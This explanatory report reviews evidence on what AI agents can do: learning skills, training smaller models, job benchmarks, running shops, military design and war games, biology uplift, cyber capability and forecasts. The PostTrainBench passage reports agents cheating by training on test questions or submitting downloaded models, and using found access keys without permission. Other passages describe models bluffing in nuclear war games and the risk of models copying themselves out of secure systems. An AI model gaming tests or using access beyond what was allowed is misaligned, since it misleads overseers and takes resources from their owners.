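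More recent work suggests that agents can produce skill files that match or beat human-written ones on benchmark tasks if software improves the files systematically. *Skill∞* (October 2026) describes an automatic method that starts from a generic file and optimizes it for the task. On SkillsBench, agents passed 60.7% of the time with these files, compared with 56.4% with human-written files and 45.5% with none. Another automatic method, SkillEvolver, reached 54.5%. Agents again did worst, at 42.9%, with files they wrote for themselves without such a method. These results don't show that a file optimized for one task would help with another.

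### Teaching a smaller model

Unlike taking notes, training changes the network itself. PostTrainBench, the source of the Gemma run, tests whether agents can use training to give a model a skill. Each agent gets a base model (one that has learned only to predict text), a test on which to improve it, internet access and ten hours on one powerful graphics processor. The agent has to find the data, choose the method and write the training code itself. Rank and colleagues used four small base models and seven tests, which covered mathematics, programming, science, health advice, creative writing and function calling (writing correct requests to software tools).

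They compared the results with the official versions of the same models, which their developers had trained to follow instructions. An agent's overall score is an average across the seven tests, and each test has a weight proportional to:

weight = 1 / (official score − base score)

The official versions score 27.5 points higher than the base models on competition mathematics and 83.5 points higher on function calling, so a point gained in mathematics counts about three times as much as one gained in function calling.

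In results Rank and colleagues published in March 2026, the best agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, scored 23.2%, compared with 7.5% for the base models and 51.1% for the official versions. But the base models reached 18.1% without any training when the researchers put a few worked examples in the prompt and used a simpler format. That gain is about two-thirds of the best agent's improvement, so much of what the agents taught may have been how to answer in the expected form.

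Agents sometimes beat the developers on narrow targets. One agent raised Gemma-3-4B to 89% on function calling, compared with 67% for Google's own version. The agent's task was easier because it could sacrifice every other ability for one test, while Google had to build a model that could also chat, write and reason. However, the agent had only ten processor hours, and official training can take thousands.

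Some agents cheated by training on the test questions or by submitting a finished model they had downloaded. Others found access keys for paid AI services and used them without permission to generate training data. Another model checked each run for forbidden data or a swapped model, and runs with either received the base model's score.

Newer agents do much better. *TrainExplorer* (November 2026) tested several on Qwen3-4B, one of the four base models. The table shows some results for the best general-purpose agent, GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex.

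| Test | Base model | Trained by the agent | Official version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function calling | 0.0% | 93.5% | 84.0% |
| School mathematics | 21.1% | 75.0% | 82.2% |
| Graduate-level science | 4.9% | 30.5% | 33.3% |
| Creative writing | 0.4% | 13.6% | 49.2% |
| Weighted average of all seven | 4.5% | 36.5% | 44.8% |

The agent closed 79% of the gap between the base model and the official version. The best agent in March had closed 36%, but that was an average over four models, so the figures aren't directly comparable. A fairer comparison is with GPT-5.5, which used the same scaffold on the same base model and scored 27.5%, nine points below its successor.

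Creative writing remains far behind. No program can check the quality of a story as exactly as it can check a function call, and the agent has to find or create examples of writing worth imitating. Developers are now working to improve agents' ability to train models. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes a way to generate many model-training tasks for an agent to practise on, so that developers can build what it learns into its own network.

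### Whether models can do the jobs

Most employers care more about whether a model can do the work than how it acquired the skill. Two large tests that compared models with professionals had very different results.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tests models on tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work, such as preparing a price quote for medical equipment or a report on an insurance claim. Other experts compare the model's work with a professional's and pick the better one or call a tie. At launch, OpenAI's researchers found that the best models were approaching the quality of experts' work. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had won 60% of its comparisons and tied another 14%, according to *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand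 and Burnham, 2026).

The 74% figure predates several generations of models. Artificial Analysis (2026) runs its own version of GDPval on newer ones and reported in September that GPT-6 Astra needed 24 turns per task, compared with 60 for Claude Opus 5. But this version ranks models against each other rather than against a professional's work, so it doesn't show how much they have improved on the February figure.

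The other test is much harder for models. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses whole projects that freelancers had already completed for clients. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the 240 projects have a median price of $200 and include animations, 3D models, architectural plans and music. Human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version as at least as good as the freelancer's. At launch, the best agent met this standard on 2.5% of projects. By July 2026, Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, compared with 8.3% for Opus 4.8.

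Better testing conditions account for some of that rise. The early agents had one hour per project, while Fable 5 had up to 24 hours, professional software and help from the critic agent. It also had a budget of $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other new models, because its tokens cost more.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Source of tasks | Written by experts for the test | Real projects sold to clients |
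| Average time for a person | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Usual product | Documents and spreadsheets | Video, audio, designs and 3D models |
| Best score, February 2026 | 74% | 4% |
| Best score, July 2026 | No comparable score | 15.8% |

Brand and Burnham attribute the low scores on the Remote Labor Index partly to the length of the projects and partly to models' weakness with images, sound and video. The July results count against the first explanation, because models did no worse on projects that had taken people longer. They could finish some kinds of digital art in minutes but failed at transcribing music, which a skilled person can do quickly. The kind of product therefore seems to matter more than how long a project takes a person, at least within this collection.

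Training prepares a language model to write reports, but to design a bathroom, it has to operate 3D software and notice when the result looks wrong. GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom that it had made with an image generator. A client who looked only at the picture would have thought the work was finished, but the 3D model was untextured and misshapen.

Automated judges can also overrate a model's work. The Center for AI Safety built one that opened the files and compared them as a client would, and adjusted it until it agreed with human judges on older models. But it accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.25%. It still ranked the models in roughly the right order, so it may be useful for tracking progress, but an employer who relied on it would have paid for a lot of work that people would have rejected.

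Both tests leave out parts of a job that people learn through experience. The model gets everything it needs at the start and hands in its work once, without asking the client questions or receiving corrections. Brand and Burnham therefore expect that models with high scores will change how people work, with more delegation and checking, before such models can replace an employee. A model could also score 100% on either test without learning anything from one task to the next.

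Newer models also have trouble completing long professional tasks. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* covers 122 tasks from 55 specialised industries. The top model, Gemini 4 Carbon, averages 77.4% but fully passes only 45.9% of the tasks. Much of its work is therefore good but incomplete, and someone has to find what is missing.

### Running a small business

An agent running a business has more chances to learn, because it can see the results of its decisions in sales, complaints and unsold stock. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) put models in charge of a simulated vending machine. In its best run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet managed the machine well and ordered new products. In its shortest run, it couldn't stock the machine, looked for a support team that didn't exist and announced that it was closing the business. When the simulation continued, the model sent an emergency email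 about unauthorised fees. Each decision would have made some sense if the business had closed, but the model never recovered from its mistaken belief that it had.

Anthropic tried the same idea with a real shop in its San Francisco office in 2025, in Project Vend. A Claude model chose the stock, set prices and talked to customers, and it lost money. Employees talked it into giving them discounts, although they were nearly all of its customers. When one employee pointed this out, the model agreed and announced that it would end the discounts, but it was offering them again within days. In a second phase, the shop mostly stopped losing money, but by then Anthropic had switched to newer models, given them better tools and imposed stricter procedures. Because people made those changes, the improvement is weak evidence that the agent had learned from its mistakes.

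Managing stock remains difficult for agents. *AutoVend* (October 2026) had five agents run a network of simulated machines supplied from a shared warehouse. Goods earn nothing while they sit in the warehouse, and every restocking visit costs money. Four of the five agents did worse than a program that followed a fixed inventory rule. Any of these models could probably explain such a rule, and an agent that can write code could turn it into a program. The agents seem to have trouble choosing a simple policy and sticking to it.

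### The dispute over continual learning

Continual learning is the ability to keep improving from experience, as a person does in a new job. In a 2025 essay, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that language models are less useful than their intelligence suggests mainly because they lack this ability. He had tried using them for work on his podcast, such as editing transcripts. They made reasonable first attempts but didn't get better over the months as an employee would have.

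Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone by giving each student one attempt, sending her away when she makes a mistake, and passing written notes to the next student. Nobody would learn to play that way, however good the notes were. He accepts that a model can learn a user's preferences during a long session, but it loses much of that understanding when the session ends or the software summarizes it.

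In *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*, a spring 2026 interview published by The Transcript Desk, Jakub Pachocki gives the opposite view. He agrees that continual learning is the goal but is "a little confused" by the idea that it needs a separate research programme. Models already learn from examples and instructions in their context, which he says is what made GPT-3 exciting. In his view, reinforcement learning teaches them to do this more efficiently. He expects further ideas to help but thinks many improvements will simply come from scale.

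The two disagree mainly about whether text can convey what a worker learns. SkillsBench supports Pachocki to some extent, because human-written files raised pass rates without any change to the models. The files contained the kind of procedure an experienced colleague would pass on. The automatically optimized files support him further, since no person had to write them.

The evidence supports Patel's argument more strongly when the agent has to decide for itself what to write down. Unaided agents wrote instructions that later agents either ignored or followed and made errors as a result, and the Project Vend shopkeeper repeated a mistake it had already acknowledged. A longer record of past work also didn't help the models in the 2025 accounting experiment, perhaps because of self-conditioning, in which earlier mistakes make a model more likely to make further ones.

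With further training, a model wouldn't need everything put into words, but it would need far more practice than one job provides. Opus 4.5 used 30,000 examples in its last round of teaching Gemma to complete short functions. A bookkeeper does twelve month-end closes a year and is usually competent after a few. The Yale Review quotes Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI, on the underlying problem: "These models somehow just generalize dramatically worse than people."

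A developer could make up for some of this by pooling the work of thousands of firms, which no human bookkeeper can do. Pooling should help with rules that all firms share, such as how to treat a deposit. It would help less with one firm's habits, such as a certain manager approving invoices by text message, which are a large part of what a new employee has to learn.

Pachocki is right that models can already learn during a task, and better models and longer contexts should let them learn more this way. But published tests mostly cover single tasks or simulations, and they don't yet show an agent improving over months in a real job as a competent employee would.

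### A check an employer can run

An employer can run a small test of this by giving an agent the same job in week one and week four. Suppose the job is to match suppliers' invoices with a company's orders and enter the payments. An accountant prepares two about equally difficult sets of 40 batches of real invoices, one for each test week, with correct answers. The agent does the first set without notes.

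During weeks two and three, the agent does ordinary work, the accountant corrects its mistakes, and the agent keeps notes on what it has learned. The employer then saves a copy of the notes and runs the agent on the second set of invoices twice, once with the notes and once without. Everything else stays the same, including the model version, tools and budget. These invoices have to be new to the agent, or the notes might contain the answers.

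Suppose the agent gets 22 of the 40 batches right in week one (55%). In week four, it gets 32 right with its notes (80%) and 26 without them (65%). Then:

total improvement = 80% − 55% = 25 points

improvement without notes = 65% − 55% = 10 points

effect of the notes = 80% − 65% = 15 points

The agent gained 10 points even without notes, perhaps because the second set was easier or by chance. An employer who had tested it only with notes would have attributed the full 25-point gain to learning.

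The remaining 15 points could be chance too. Suppose the agent got eight batches right only with its notes and two right only without them. If the notes made no difference, a split at least this uneven in either direction would happen about 11% of the time. With 80 batches and a split of 16 to four, the figure would be about 1%. Running each batch several times also reduces the influence of chance.

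If the agent's notes don't help, the employer can run the second set again with a page of instructions written by an experienced employee. If the agent does well with that page, it can use good notes but can't write them. The employer might still get useful work from it by having a person maintain the instructions.

The second set should also include a change, such as a supplier that has started to offer a discount for early payment. An agent that has learned the job will notice that its note on this supplier is out of date, while one that only follows its notes will pay the old amount. A few batches from another company would show how much of the improvement carries over. The employer should also record how long the accountant spends on corrections. Ideally, it would give a new employee the same invoices and the same amount of help, to test Patel's claim that a person would improve faster.

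## Designing military technologies

A defence ministry may wait years for the first flight of an aircraft it has ordered, whereas an employer can find out within weeks whether an agent has learned to process invoices. Somebody else has to make the parts and fly the aircraft, but a language model can contribute text, calculations or code at nearly every stage. Armed forces publish little about how well models do this work, so most of the public evidence comes from civilian engineering.

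### From a requirement to a weapon in use

Development usually begins with a requirement, a statement of what the armed forces need, such as how long an unarmed surveillance drone has to stay in the air and in what weather. Engineers then propose concepts, analyse and simulate the promising ones, and work out one design in enough detail for a workshop to build it. The first examples go through tests. If they pass, a factory produces more and crews learn to use them. A failure at any stage can send the work back to an earlier one.

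| Stage | What a language model can contribute | What else the stage needs |
|---|---|---|
| Stating a requirement | Draft wording, checks for contradictions | Users' experience, officials who decide what to pay for |
| Proposing a concept | Options, comparisons with existing systems | Knowledge of what has failed before, much of it unpublished |
| Analysis and simulation | Calculations, code, many simulated trials | Measurements that show whether the simulation is accurate |
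| Detailed design | Specifications, circuit descriptions, software | Suppliers' data, engineers who answer for the result |
| Building | Written instructions, help with finding faults | Workshops, materials, practised hands |
| Testing | Test plans, analysis of the results | A working example, test ranges, instruments |
| Production | Schedules, inspection software | Factories, trained workers, steady supplies |
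| Use | Manuals, maintenance advice | Crews, spare parts, ways to respond to an enemy's countermeasures |

Most of the work in the first four stages happens in documents and software, and a model can do some of it alone. In the last four, the model mostly advises people. Readers can easily overrate an impressive concept that nobody has tried, as Si and colleagues' reviewers did with research ideas. But a model that is useful only in the early stages could still speed up a weapons programme that already has workshops and test ranges.

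### Engineering designs checked by simulation

Models answer many textbook engineering questions well, but those questions usually have one right answer. Design problems have many acceptable solutions, each of which has to meet several requirements at once. In *Toward Engineering AGI*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) tested models on 101 design tasks from nine fields, including robotics, structures, control systems and digital hardware. Engineering students and researchers proposed the tasks, and faculty experts reviewed them. Each task came with a reference design to show that a solution existed.

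The model submitted a design in a fixed format, and a program scored it using a simulation or a set of checks, so a persuasive explanation earned no credit. A design passed only if it met every requirement, though it could also earn partial credit.

The best model, OpenAI's o3, passed 34% of the time, and the older GPT-4o passed 16%. o3 passed 63% of its attempts in robotics and 24% in mechanical systems. None of the 12 models or settings passed a single attempt at analog circuit design, though that field had only five tasks. Each model had three independent attempts per task, so, unlike an engineer, it couldn't use the simulator's report on one attempt to improve the next.

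All of these models are now well out of date. Mercor's newer test of civilian engineering projects, on which the top score is 48.3%, is a better guide to current ability, but its tasks and scoring are too different for the two figures to show a trend. Guo and colleagues also set small tasks. Their average prompt was under 800 tokens, or about a page of text, whereas the requirements for a military vehicle can fill volumes.

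*LLMs for Engineering* (Simonds, 2025) did let models learn from the simulator. The models designed amateur rockets of the kind that university teams enter in competitions. One task was to reach a target altitude, and the other was to land near a chosen point. The simulator simulated each design's flight and gave the design a score out of 100, which also reflected cost and safety. The model then saw its earlier designs and their results before it tried again. For comparison, one person with several years' experience in such competitions did the same tasks with the same software and ten attempts.

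| | Altitude task | Landing task |
|---|---|---|
| Human expert, first attempt | 44.3 | 46 |
| Human expert, best attempt | 76.6 | 91.6 |
| Best general-purpose model, after repeated attempts | 75.7 | 71.8 |
| Small model after reinforcement learning | 80.0 | 95.6 |

On the altitude task, the leading models' first designs scored well above the expert's first, which suggests they had absorbed a fair amount of engineering from their training. The expert then improved faster and peaked on the fifth attempt. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came within a point of that score but didn't beat it in 30 attempts. On the harder landing task, the best model, o1, finished almost 20 points behind the expert. The comparison slightly favours the models, because their progress scores are the best of three runs.

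The models learned something from the simulator's feedback, since repeated attempts with its results led to higher scores than picking the best of ten independent designs. They were weak at deciding what to change next, but reinforcement learning largely removed this weakness. A 7-billion-parameter model that started with much worse designs than the larger models beat the expert on both tasks after training in the simulator.

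The small model needed about 3,000 simulated flights to outperform the expert, who had ten. It became very good at two tasks in one simulator, but Simonds did not test whether it had improved at other engineering. The expert was one amateur competitor, as Simonds acknowledges, not a professional aerospace engineer. Still, the experiment shows that a low score from a general-purpose model can be a poor guide to what a developer could achieve with a simulator and a clear measure of success.

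### A chip design that reached the factory

The strongest recent evidence comes from computer chips. OpenAI's *Advancing chip design with OpenAI models* (November 2026) describes how the company's models improved parts of its own chip, Jalapeño, and of AMD's next flagship graphics processor. The models rewrote some of the code that engineers use to describe the chips' circuits. Engineers usually judge the result by a measure that combines power, performance and area (the silicon a circuit takes up).

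The 14% improvement reported by Ferreira (2026) in *OpenAI helped AMD improve its upcoming flagship GPU design by 14% PPA* does not apply to the whole processor. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI开始优化芯片“大脑”* (2026), 14% was the largest improvement on key blocks of the design, which AMD's engineers had already optimised heavily. On AMD's next flagship central processor, the gains were in single digits. OpenAI says the graphics work took under five months and estimates that it would normally take about a year. No second team did the same work without the models to test that estimate.

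AMD has put some of the changes into a design it recently sent for manufacture and is keeping others for later versions. OpenAI estimates that changes proposed by its models, starting with GPT-4o in early 2025, cut the area of Jalapeño's basic circuits by about 13% in one type of computing unit and 10% in another. Tests of the manufactured chip confirmed the improvements. OpenAI (2026) announced Jalapeño in June with its partner Broadcom and said the chip had gone from design to production in nine months, with help from its models.

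These results are far better than one would expect from the older benchmark, where the same GPT-4o passed only 10% of attempts at digital hardware design. Newer models explain some of the difference, but the work also suits a language model unusually well. The model starts with a working design in text, and existing software can check whether a rewritten circuit still computes the same thing and estimate its size and power use before anyone makes it. The model can therefore try many versions and keep only the good ones.

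Few military technologies offer such convenient conditions. The electronics inside them come closest, and a better chip can be used in a radar as easily as in a data centre. An engine or a ship's hull is harder to check from its description. Even with the chips, engineers at AMD and OpenAI chose which blocks to improve, and companies with advanced factories had to make the chips.

### What a simulator leaves untested

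Simonds used a simulator that had predicted the peak altitude of documented flights to within 2%, but he notes that it can't capture everything involved in manufacturing a rocket or the conditions it would fly in. He also found that small changes to a design sometimes had a disproportionate effect on the flight. Real parts always differ a little from their drawings, so a rocket that scored well in the simulator might do badly once built.

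Optimisation can make this problem worse. If the simulator overestimates how well some unusual design performs, a model that searches thousands of designs is likely to find that design because its score is inflated. This resembles reward hacking, except that the model doesn't have to tamper with anything. Engineers can reduce the risk by simulating many slightly different copies of each design, and by building a few to check whether their measured performance matches the simulation.

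Physical trials are also slow. A team that flew one rocket a week would need almost 58 years to match the small model's 3,000 simulated flights. A robot that built the rockets would probably struggle with precise movements, a problem StellarEdge AI saw even in simulation. A process that produces one good example may also not work for producing a thousand.

Military equipment can pass its tests and still fail in use. *Off Target* (2026), a paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes two such failures of the Patriot air-defence system. In 1991, a software error in a battery's timing system caused the battery to miss an incoming missile, which killed 28 American soldiers. In 2003, Patriots shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three allied service members. The equipment had been through every stage of development, but these faults appeared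 only in war. If a language model designed an interceptor that performed excellently in a simulator, that result would not show whether the interceptor would fail in similar ways in use.

### Drafting plans and playing war games

Military planning is a different skill from engineering. A planner takes the available forces as given and proposes courses of action, meaning ways to use those forces to carry out a mission. These plans are mostly text, so language models can draft them quickly. In *COA-GPT* (2024), Goecks and Waytowich of the US Army's research laboratory had a model produce courses of action within seconds and tested them in a military version of the computer game StarCraft II. Such a test can show whether a plan works under the game's rules, but those rules leave out problems such as units getting lost or misreading orders.

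In an article for West Point's Modern War Institute, three US Army researchers, Hawkins, Zaroukian and Raglin, discuss what a commander would need to know about such a plan. In their example, a unit has orders to reach a place by a certain time. Whether it can do so depends on factors such as fuel, terrain and its soldiers' skills, and a mistake about any of them can ruin a well-argued plan. They compare this to reasoning that penguins can fly because all birds can fly, which is valid logic with a false premise.

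They also describe an officer at an Army workshop who worried about recommending an AI-generated course of action to his commander without being able to say why it was the best one. A model will give reasons if asked, but the researchers warn that nobody knows whether those reasons produced the plan. They wrote just after OpenAI released its first reasoning model. Current models make fewer plain logical errors, but better logic doesn't help a model that has the wrong information about a bridge.

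War games test whether a model can adapt to an opponent. A 2025 study by Payne and Alloui-Cros used the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. Over nearly 32,000 decisions, Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents, while OpenAI's models kept cooperating even against hostile ones and did much worse as a result. Claude adapted more flexibly.

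In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) simulated a more realistic crisis. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and privately chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and the models saw only descriptions of them, without numbers indicating their severity.

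Over 329 turns, the models wrote about 780,000 words of strategic reasoning. They considered what the other side believed, and sometimes announced peaceful intentions while preparing to attack. In this setting, a gap between words and actions can be a deliberate bluff, unlike the lapses in the knowing-doing experiments. No model ever chose to give in or withdraw, even when it was losing badly. Threats led to escalation more often than to compliance.

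The win rates, which leave out games a model played against itself, depended heavily on whether the game had a deadline.

| Model | All games | No deadline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 67% | 100% | 33% |
| GPT-5.2 | 50% | 0% | 75% |

Gemini won 33% overall. The reversal is large but based on few games, since the reported totals imply only four to eight for each of the four percentages on the right. For either model alone, chance would produce a reversal at least this large about 6% of the time. It is safer to conclude that a model's skill in one scenario is a weak predictor of its skill in another.

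Other studies find that models' strategic choices depend on the setting. Payne cites a 2024 study that compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the researchers framed the scenario. They also couldn't represent meaningful differences between opponents, although later models may do better at this. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gave nine models the same decision in a fictional conflict and changed only the language of the prompt. The full title implies that models were less likely to recommend a nuclear strike when asked in Japanese. The researchers presented the decision as a move in a board game because several models refused to answer a direct question about nuclear use. This is another reason not to treat the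 answers as the advice a government would get.

A fluent strategy shows that a model can keep track of a long contest, draw on strategic theory and reason about an opponent. These abilities could help a staff officer who wants more options to consider. However, a model that wins in Payne's simulation has only beaten another language model under rules that he wrote. The win doesn't show that the plan would work during a fuel shortage, or that a human opponent would react as the model expects. Payne thinks such simulations are useful for analysis only if researchers calibrate them against what they know of human reasoning.

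CNAS describes a January 2026 strategy in which the US Defense Department accepted imperfectly aligned systems as a smaller risk than moving too slowly. CNAS thinks models have so far been held back mainly by limited ability, including in planning a whole operation, but it expects trust to become the main obstacle as they improve. A planning model that does well in tests may still have learned to pursue the wrong goal, and war is particularly likely to produce situations that the tests did not cover.

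### Novices in a real laboratory

Biology provides the best direct test of whether a model's knowledge helps people do physical work. Language models outperform experts on several written tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting, and they also help beginners with such tests. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices answered written questions and did coding tasks, either with language models or with only the internet. Access to models raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The paper reports this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, and accuracy rose by a factor of about 3.5. On one test with long written answers, the models made no clear difference.

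Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a similar comparison in a working laboratory. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block risky biology questions. The other 76 had the internet but no language models. Participants worked alone on five tasks relevant to biosecurity, for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They received goals but no instructions. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

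The main measure was whether a participant completed a core set of three tasks. Four people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five people without them (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant, and neither were the differences on individual tasks.

The models may still have helped a little. People with models succeeded more often on four of the five tasks, most clearly in cell culture, where 69% succeeded, compared with 55% of those without. They were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that access to language models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with a small disadvantage or a substantial benefit, but not with the very large benefit that test scores might suggest.

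The evidence that a lack of tacit knowledge caused the failures is mixed. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, presumably because videos can show manual technique. But novices did better than expected at cell culture, which the researchers had thought would depend heavily on tacit knowledge. On another task, the models often gave wrong technical details, so some of the failures came from bad advice. Beginners also have trouble noticing bad advice or asking the right follow-up questions. In cell culture, the only task with enough successes to check, people who used the models more did not do better.

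The trial's participants were novices, and a trained biologist might get much more out of the same model. The models date from mid-2025, and current ones, several generations later, make fewer mistakes and can use specialised software. But the participants did separate tasks in a laboratory that was already fully equipped, so they did not have to do everything a real project would require.

The trial could also easily have missed a real effect, because so few people succeeded in either group. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 19% without models and 40% with them. If models had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, raising the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, a trial of this size would have detected the effect only about 36% of the time. If models had tripled the odds, it would have detected the effect 73% of the time. The result is good evidence that mid-2025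 models didn't have a dramatic effect on beginners, but it doesn't rule out a smaller one, and it is little evidence about the models of December 2026.

### What developers conclude about weapons

AI developers have to make this judgment for each new model. Several have set thresholds for dangerous abilities, above which they promise stronger safeguards, and they report their conclusions in the system cards released with their models. In *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026), Anthropic treated that model as having reached its lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons, which covers existing weapons. In November it judged that a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the higher threshold, which covers novel weapons.

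These conclusions are consistent with the laboratory trial. A threshold is a judgment about how much a model could help someone, and a developer has good reason to act before anyone proves that a model has helped. The models the conclusions are about are also more than a year newer than those in the trial. Neither conclusion means that a model has produced a weapon or could produce one by itself.

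The two thresholds roughly follow the stages of development. With a known weapon, somebody has already shown that the concept works, and a model could help by explaining or correcting what others have done. A novel weapon would need a new concept and experiments to test it. Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator who reviews system cards in detail, agreed with Anthropic's judgment in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), but doubted that its tests would catch a sudden jump in ability in advance. Written questions are poorly suited to this because models already do very well on them, and a trial like Hong and colleagues' takes longer than the interval between some model releases.

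### Why cyber capability is an exception

Most of the obstacles in this section are physical, and few of them apply to cyber weapons. The design is code, which a model can write. An agent can test the code on a copy of the target system and see within seconds whether it worked. If it failed, the agent can read the error and try again, thousands of times if necessary. Production only requires copying the file. The eight stages of development therefore reduce to a loop of writing, testing and revising code, which a language model with ordinary programming tools can carry out alone.

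The same features make hacking easy to practise and to score, so models have improved quickly. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026) reports that this Chinese model scored 81% on a hacking test, compared with 33% for its predecessor. The score rose even though the developer, Moonshot, had removed material on cyberattacks from the training data to limit misuse. Without that step, the score would have been 90.5%. Removing the material may have had so little effect because much of the skill comes from a general ability to read and repair software. A developer can't remove that ability without making the model worse at the programming work its customers pay for.

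Hacking tests are closer to the real task than engineering tests are, but they still leave out parts of a real operation. Their tasks have solutions, and an agent can usually fail many times without consequences. Against a defended network, a failed attempt may alert the defenders, who can then fix the weakness. To build an accurate copy of the target, an attacker also needs details of its setup, which may be hard to get.

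Hacking is also on Carlsmith's list of abilities that confer power. CNAS points out that as recently as 2025, models lacked the skill and independence to copy themselves out of a reasonably secure system, which would cost their operators most of their control over them. CNAS no longer considers it safe to assume that models can't do this, because their cyber abilities are improving so fast. To build a new aircraft, an AI system would need a factory and people willing to work in it, but it could write and test an attack on a computer network with the tools developers already give programming agents.

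## Why the gap may close and what could keep it open

An agent can practise hacking thousands of times because it finds out at once whether an attack worked. Most other work gives slower or vaguer feedback, so fast progress in hacking may not predict progress elsewhere. *General Reasoning in LLMs* gives a broader reason to expect the gap to close: models that can do something unreliably now will probably do it reliably later.

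The series began in June 2024 by asking whether language models could reason about unfamiliar problems at all. In a later experiment, models did scientific research in small invented domains, but not dependably. The series relied on METR's trend to argue that they would become dependable. It gave an 85% chance that models would come to contribute meaningfully to AI research, and an 80% chance that they would do the large majority of cognitive tasks as well as most people. Both figures assume that developers don't run short of data or computing power. The first prediction has come true, since agents at OpenAI now complete research tasks without help.

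### The record on software tasks

METR's time horizons provide a way to test the claim. If it is right, tasks that one model completes half the time should fall within a later model's 80% horizon.

On METR's tasks, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview could be expected to succeed four times out of five on tasks longer than those GPT-5 completed half the time. In August 2025, GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). When METR added the newer model nine months later, its 80% horizon was about 3.1 hours. Both horizons had grown about 7.5-fold, so the 50% horizon was still about five and a half times the 80% horizon. The comparison is rough because METR revised its tasks in between and the margins of error are wide.

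How soon models can do a task reliably depends on the success rate required. Kinniment and colleagues found in November 2026 that the length of task models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. At that pace, models' success rate on a given task would rise from 50% to 80% in about nine months. Going from 50% to 99% would take about 22 months if agents failed at a constant rate, and about three years under Ord's newer formula. METR expects the length of task models can complete at higher success rates to follow a similar trend, but it has not measured this.

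Growth has also sped up. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) gives the three earlier figures in this table.

| Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run trend to 2025 | 210 days | 3.3 times |
| 2024 | 185 days | 3.9 times |
| January to August 2025 | 135 days | 6.5 times |
| METR's November 2026 update | 3.6 months | 10 times |

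The estimates come from different versions of METR's task set, and METR has warned that the trend is somewhat sensitive to which tasks it includes. The exponential growth is less controversial. METR found that an exponential curve fitted its results up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, and it has seen no sign of a slowdown. Nguyen and Fithian question the minutes and hours on METR's chart but not the growth. Their statistical models ignore release dates, so they don't build a trend into the results.

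Mythos Preview's 50% horizon was about 17 hours, but METR trusted its older tasks only up to 16 hours. If horizons have doubled every 3.6 months since May, the longest would now be roughly 65 hours. That is an extrapolation, but other tests also suggest that models can do very long programming tasks. *Import AI 466* (Clark, 2026) describes MirrorCode, a benchmark from METR and the research group Epoch AI, on which models completed programming tasks that would take a person a week. As of July, models still could not solve the benchmark's hardest tasks.

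### Forecasts that missed

Progress on software has surprised people who follow it closely. On 14 January 2026, when the leading model, Claude Opus 4.5, had a 50% horizon of about five hours, Cotra published a forecast for the end of the year. The trend from 2019 to 2025 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by December, but she raised her median guess to 24 because growth might have sped up. She put a 20% chance on a horizon below about 15 hours and 20% on one above about 40.

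In February, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. That was still below Cotra's forecast of 24 hours, but growing from five hours to 24 takes about 2.3 doublings, and about 1.3 of them had already happened with ten months of the year left. In early March, Cotra wrote that it was no longer very plausible that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks by December, and she raised her guess to over 100 hours. She did not take the 12-hour estimate literally, because its 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. But agents had also written a web browser and a C compiler, which turns code into instructions a computer can run. These projects would take one person weeks or months, although their specifications were unusually precise.

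Other forecasts were too high. In early 2025, ryan_greenblatt saw reasonably compelling arguments that much more reinforcement learning could soon produce an eight-hour horizon. By August, GPT-5 had reached a horizon of a little over two hours. A commenter replying to tdo noted that one curve from *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very rapid AI progress, implied an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of that year. The best models METR measured around then had an 80% horizon of about one hour. Forecasters have made large mistakes in both directions, even about the one kind of work with a long series of measurements.

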